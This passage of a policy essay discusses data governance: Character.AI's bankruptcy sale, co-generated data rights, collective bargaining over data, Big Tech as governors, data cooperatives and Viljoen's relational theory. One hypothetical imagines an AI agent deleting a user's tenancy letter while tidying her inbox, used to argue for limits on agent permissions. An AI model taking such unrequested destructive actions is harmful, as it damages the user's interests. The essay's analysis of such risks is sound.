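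Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, describes how the states had already persuaded the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users. On 24 November the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the approval depended on Character.AI naming the bidder's backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The ombudsman then withdrew an objection to the choice of bidder, according to Giella.

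Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denied selling user data to "a data buyer", saying the new owner would keep the platform running and users would keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

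Leaving out the minors' accounts improves on the sale that the states had objected to. Character.AI did not say why it made the change, but the states had pressed hard on this point. But the exclusion probably misses children who gave a false age, and the buyer also gets the AI models. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, so children's conversations may have shaped a model even if their chats are not sold. The court could look into this. Jones notes that Character.AI told the buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

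Adult users could delete their accounts or export their data, but they had no collective vote on the buyer or the terms. State officials and the ombudsman argued on their behalf. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, nevertheless called the auction "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders", using "stakeholders" in the loose business sense that worried Kaminski and Malgieri. People like Owen, whom adult users discussed with their chatbots, had even less of a role than the users, and their stories will move with the accounts if the court approves the sale.

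The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025, and Wong wrote about it in *The Globe and Mail* that April. States objected there too, and the court appointed an ombudsman. The eventual buyer, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, promised to honour the company's privacy policies and customers' right to delete their data. A bankruptcy sale can therefore bind the buyer to earlier promises, but these were made to customers and not to the relatives who share much of their DNA and had no accounts to delete.

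### Turning co-generation into a legal claim

Lawyers have an idea close to Wong's co-creation. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, defines co-generated data as data that people or entities besides the data holder helped to generate. It defines a "data right" as a right against whoever holds the data. Such a right can arise from how the data was generated, or the law can grant it in the public interest.

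This definition makes a vague stake specific enough that a court could apply it. A claimant would have to identify the holder, show a ground for the claim and ask for something specific. Massey and colleagues list the usual requests, including access, moving the data elsewhere, correction, deletion and stopping a particular use. None of these requires ownership, which fits Wong's view, as she told UBC Magazine, that data are "about me, but it's not mine". The EU's Data Act already gives users of connected products, such as cars, a right to data that their use generates.

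The two grounds also distinguish cases that Wong tends to treat alike. Nadia could base a claim on having written the messages. Owen could not, but a legislature could give him a right in the public interest. The same is true of Samantha Johnson, whose background check listed other people's crimes.

Massey and colleagues studied six cases, from paid data work to image generators, and found significant gaps in the rights of communities and collectives. They also found gaps around AI-generated works and technology that users help to improve. Companies often settle these matters through terms and conditions, which do not always work as intended. Developers often keep their training data secret, so someone like Nadia who contributed to a model may be unable to prove it. Even if she could, it is unclear whether she would have any right over what the model produces.

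### Where data rules run out

Wong's claim that regulating data in effect regulates algorithms is weakest for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Suppose Nadia gives an agent access to her email and asks it to tidy her inbox, and it deletes a letter about her tenancy. This could happen even if the developer had collected all the agent's training data with consent. Nadia would have benefited from a limit on what the agent could delete without asking, a way to undo its actions and a rule about who pays for the damage.

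Wong could answer that she wants to constrain how companies use data as well as how they collect it, and that an agent reading email is using data. That covers some cases, such as an agent that forwards Nadia's messages to a stranger. But if everything a computer does counts as using data, then "regulate data" just means "regulate computers", and the advice no longer helps lawmakers decide where to start.

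Training on machine-made data creates a different gap. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without records of human games. There was no co-creation in Wong's sense, where one person acts and someone else records the act, so there was no data source to consult. A limit on collecting data about people would not have slowed AlphaZero's training.

Machine-made text is a harder case because it may be derived from people's words. A company could train one model on Nadia's conversation, use it to generate a million imaginary conversations and train a second model on those. Some of them might mention Owen's bakery. Even if none did, some of the second model's ability would come from real people's chats. Jones argues that modifying a model does not remove the commercial benefit a company gained from unlawful data, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to a second model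 trained on the first one's output. But a rule would have to specify which later models it covered, or companies could escape it by adding one more round of training.

Data rules can still do a lot about the harms in Character.AI's case, which came from recording intimate conversations and treating them as assets. For agents and systems like AlphaZero, governments would need rules on permissions, testing and liability, or on computing power, which Wong also lists among AI's needs. Under the all-affected principle, people could have a stake in those rules too. Nadia, for example, has as much reason to want a say in what the agent may delete as in what the chatbot company may record.

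## Giving people a collective say over powerful companies

Nadia has almost no chance of getting that say by herself, because the company would hardly notice if she left. Wong, the criminology researcher Jamie Duncan and the political scientist David Lake think this is true of nearly everyone whose data a large company holds. They conclude in *Why data about people are so hard to govern* (2025) that people need some form of collective data governance, meaning rules that a group makes and enforces together.

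### Why one person cannot bargain

Their argument starts from the economics of data. A single data point is worth close to nothing to a collector, so the person it describes has little to bargain with. The firms with the most data can make the most accurate predictions, which favours a few very large ones. Data are also valuable mainly when combined with the algorithms that analyse them, which the firms own too, so someone who took a copy of their data elsewhere would leave most of the value behind.

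Suppose a service has a billion users and earns $40 a year from each. If one user leaves, the company loses $40 out of $40 billion. If an organised group of ten million leaves, it loses $400 million a year, so it should at least agree to meet the group. But $400 million is only 40 cents for each of the billion users. If the group demands a change for everyone that would cost a dollar per user a year, the company saves money by letting the group leave. The group could ask for much more if the change applied only to its members, since the company could spend up to $40 a year on each member before it would be better off losing them. But that deal would exclude people like Owen, who appear in the data but do not use the service.

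These figures assume that everyone would carry out the threat. If only one member in ten would really leave, the company stands to lose $40 million, or 4 cents per user.

Almost all of the group's power in this example comes from its members being customers, not from their data. The company would still have data on 990 million people, and if the ten million were fairly typical, it could predict people's behaviour about as well as before. A group's data give it much more power when nobody else can supply similar data. For example, a company building speech recognition for a language with 50,000 speakers needs data from those speakers.

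Organising is also hard, Wong says, because it takes time, may have social consequences and requires coordinating people from different backgrounds. In a group of ten million, each member can reasonably leave the work to the others, since one person's absence doesn't weaken the group. Collective action usually needs a group small enough for people to feel invested, or someone willing to take on these burdens for everybody. Activists did so in the campaigns against land mines and torture, and Wong hopes that people will do the same for data.

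The paper's abstract fits a little awkwardly with Wong's idea that people actively co-create data. She and her colleagues write that data are co-created, but then describe individuals as "the object from which data are culled". That sounds even more passive than "subject", the word she wants to replace. The phrase probably describes people's bargaining power fairly, though, and the economic argument works equally well for people who did nothing to create the data.

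### Companies as governors

Wong thinks large technology companies govern people as well as sell them things. Wong defines governing as creating order around shared expectations, which involves setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. By this definition, Meta governs what more than 3 billion people can post, which is more people than any state has. Wong (2024) gives more ordinary examples in *Big Tech*. Twitter decided how many characters a message could have, then gave paying users more. Apple decided what developers had to do to reach iPhone owners and charged them a 30% commission.

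In 2023 Google and Meta threatened to block news in Canada in a dispute over paying publishers. Meta began blocking it that August, while Google reached a deal with the government. Wong used the threats to show how a company's decision can affect freedom of expression for millions of people who had no part in making it.

Political scientists usually explain the influence of non-state bodies by their authority, meaning that others think it right to defer to them. In a lecture at UBC (2025), Wong argued that large technology companies rely on power instead, because they are so embedded in modern society that they can get people to do things they otherwise would not. She was less consistent a year earlier in *Big Tech*, where she first suggests that these companies lack authority and later discusses the source of "their authority". The lecture's version seems better, because someone who accepts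 Apple's new terms to keep a phone working has not agreed that Apple ought to set them.

Wong concludes that policymakers and citizens must "govern the governors", according to Carleton University's report on another of her lectures. In January 2026 she returned to the subject in *The Globe and Mail*, under the headline "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives".

Wong's definition of governing is broad enough to cover a shopping centre, which has rules and guards to enforce them, yet few people would want a vote on how to run one. The case for a say in Meta's rules depends on how much those rules affect people and how hard it is to leave. But if Wong is right that Meta governs, it matters less that nobody is a citizen of a company. People who live under a governor's rules without helping to make them are subjects in the sense she dislikes. The traditional remedy is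 to make them citizens, with votes or representatives, which is rather more than Wong asks for when she calls them stakeholders.

### Four ways to make the rules

Wong and colleagues examine three attempts to govern data. The GDPR is a public attempt. Apple's "privacy nutrition labels", a private one, summarise on an app's download page what data the app collects. Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre, a collective one, is a non-profit that helps First Nations, who are Indigenous peoples, govern data about their communities. Elsewhere, Wong discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or restore posts.

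| Case | Who sets the rules? | Who enforces them? | What can a person change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | EU lawmakers | National data protection authorities and courts | Mostly what happens to their own data |
| Apple's privacy labels | Apple | Apple | Which apps they install |
| First Nations Information Governance Centre | First Nations, using principles the centre promotes | First Nations, most effectively when they hold the data | Their community's decisions, as a member |
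| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Meta, which must follow the board's rulings on individual cases | Whether a particular post stays up, if the board takes the case |

Apple's privacy labels give people information about how an app uses their data, but no say in it. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and a user who dislikes what a label discloses can only avoid the app. Avoiding the app does not help someone whose phone number is in the contacts of a friend who installs it.

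The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, puts a real limit on Meta. According to Wong, Meta supplied the initial money but keeps the board at arm's length, and the board had decided 34 cases by February 2023. In the best-known case, it upheld Facebook's ban on Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 but asked the company to set a time limit, and Facebook chose two years. Wong thinks the board has proved some of its critics wrong. But it rules on posts, not on what data Meta collects, and users elect neither its members nor the people who make Meta's rules.

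The GDPR has much more force, because regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. But it relies too heavily on individuals. Duncan (2023) points out in *Data protection beyond data rights* that Europeans can make collective claims mostly for compensation, after the harm has happened.

Wong and colleagues expect public solutions in general to fall short, because companies' power over individuals in the market will carry over into politics. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (2026) gives this view some support. It describes dominant companies trying to weaken, delay or bypass regulation, often with methods that seem designed to hide how much they lobby.

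But the companies do lose. Wong notes that regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere have started to restrict Apple's App Store practices. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) reports that candidates across the United States won in November's midterm elections after campaigning against large technology companies, and that voters overwhelmingly passed local measures to curb data centres. The winning candidates may not manage to pass new laws, and Marwick still lists comprehensive privacy legislation as something for Congress to do, but the results suggest that the companies' wealth does not translate directly into votes.

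Politics also offers a way around the bargaining problem. One vote gives a person about as little power as their data does, but elections combine votes, and parties have a reason to pay for the organising. Most users of a chatbot or a social network have nobody to organise them. In Character.AI's 2026 bankruptcy sale, state attorneys general took on that role for users who had never organised, so public and collective remedies may not be sharply distinct.

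### Unions and cooperatives for data

Duncan studied organisations that try to give people a permanent collective say over their data. In a data trust, a trustee manages data in the interests of the people the data describe. Members of a data cooperative own it and control it democratically. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of delivery and ride-share drivers, let its members pool data from their work to find out when and where they could earn the most. Salus Coop in Barcelona supported health research while giving people control over how researchers used their data. Data unions are more confrontational. The Dutch Datavakbond wanted to bargain collectively with Facebook and Google, but Duncan found that such unions were still mostly advocacy groups that the platforms had not recognised.

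These organisations all have problems. Trustees may have to serve people whose interests conflict. Cooperatives have to compete with firms that pay workers less and use data more freely. Some blockchain-based groups let members vote directly on how to sell their data, but Duncan doubts that most people want constant referendums. The EU's Data Governance Act lets intermediaries negotiate terms for a group, but when Duncan was writing, people could not delegate their GDPR rights to an intermediary.

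Another difficulty for unions is that withholding data hurts a company much less than withholding labour. A courier strike stops that evening's deliveries, but a company whose users stop supplying data can still use what it has already collected. Even when workers win recognition, the company may not stay to negotiate. Duncan describes how couriers in Canada won the right to unionise in 2020, and their platform, Foodora, then left the country. Under pressure from the union, it paid about $3.5 million to people who had lost work.

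### Groups that do not know they exist

Drivers know that they are drivers, but many of the groups that matter in datafication exist only inside a company's model. An insurer's software might find that people who rent, shop late at night and have recently changed phones make more claims, and the insurer might then charge them all more. These people would share a grievance, but they wouldn't know each other or know that the group exists.

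Wong acknowledged to the Schwartz Reisman Institute that collective action needs a common cause. This is a serious difficulty for her remedy, because the people who most need collective governance may be the least able to organise it.

The First Nations centre avoids the difficulty because First Nations were communities long before anyone collected digital data about them. They have governments, and their members generally know who they are. The centre promotes the principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, and can access it wherever it is. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other principles much easier to enforce. A community that has its own health survey on its own servers can turn down a researcher's request. Its data are also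 hard to replace, like those of the 50,000 speakers, because researchers could not answer questions about that community by surveying other Canadians.

This makes the centre an impressive example but a difficult one to copy. It also deals largely with surveys, research and government records, and a First Nations teenager on Instagram has no more influence over Meta than any other teenager. Its principles do not fit neatly with Wong's theory either, because they begin with ownership, whereas she argues that co-creation gives neither side a full claim to data. She could reply that ownership here means a people's authority to govern itself, not a right to sell. That seems right, but it makes self-government, rather than co-creation, the source of the claim to data.

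Wong's proposed right to data literacy is partly meant to help people see what they have in common. She praises Estonia for teaching data literacy extensively in schools. In other countries, she would rely on libraries for now. She points to community programmes as evidence that people can grasp the basics without becoming data scientists. She would also train engineers to consider how their inventions will affect society.

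A good library course could teach one of the insurer's customers that companies sort people in this way, and that her premium might depend on it. But only the insurer knows which group she is in and who else is in it, so she needs it to disclose its categories. Marwick's proposal to make companies give researchers access to data could help too, since a researcher might discover and publicise the pattern. A campaign group could then find some of the late-night shoppers, who could together use the group right to contest that Kaminski and Malgieri want. Publishing a list of the group's members would be a bad idea, but the insurer could pass on a message from the campaigners without revealing any names.

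### Viljoen's democratic alternative

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to everyone with the same features. One person's data can therefore help or harm people who never supplied any. Individual rights cannot represent all these interests, so she wants democratic institutions to weigh them, which would not require strangers to find each other.

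Viljoen illustrates this with Waterorg, one of two imaginary organisations that collect data on household water use. Waterorg needs the data to share out water fairly as droughts get worse. Cate, a resident, worries that someone will use such data against her. Refusing to supply her own would not help much, because Waterorg could infer her habits from similar households nearby. But if many people refused, Waterorg could not plan properly, and residents of poorer, drought-prone areas would suffer most. Both Cate and those residents have an interest in how Waterorg treats the whole town's data, so both need representation when it sets the rules.

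Viljoen thinks that Waterorg may even make data collection compulsory if households have a real say over why and how it collects the data. Watercorp, the other organisation, gives them no such say, and letting them leave or paying them would not fix that. The Clearview settlement had the same defect because it offered people shares but no control over their faces.

Viljoen's theory covers several cases that are hard to explain through co-creation. Samantha Johnson would have an interest in how screening companies match names, and the DNA donor's brother would have an interest in what the testing company does, although neither supplied the data. The theory is also clearer about useful data collection than Wong's call for balance. Governments already gather tax records, employment statistics and health data on a huge scale, and Viljoen would build on the best of this work, with confidentiality,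 strong public accountability and strict limits on what the data can be used for.

Viljoen's proposal works best where an institution already covers the people affected. A town can elect a board to oversee its water data, but a social network with users in most countries has no equivalent electorate. Viljoen accepts that someone must decide which public should govern which data, and how to protect minorities within that public. For example, a majority of policyholders might support higher premiums for people who shop late at night.

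Democratic governments can also use data to harm people. In one of Viljoen's examples, US immigration officers use people's movement patterns to detain undocumented immigrants. These immigrants have more at stake in the data than almost anyone, but they cannot vote for the government that uses the data. An institution that represented only citizens would leave them out. Wong's choice of "stakeholder" over "citizen" has an advantage here because it gives people a claim to be heard regardless of their citizenship.
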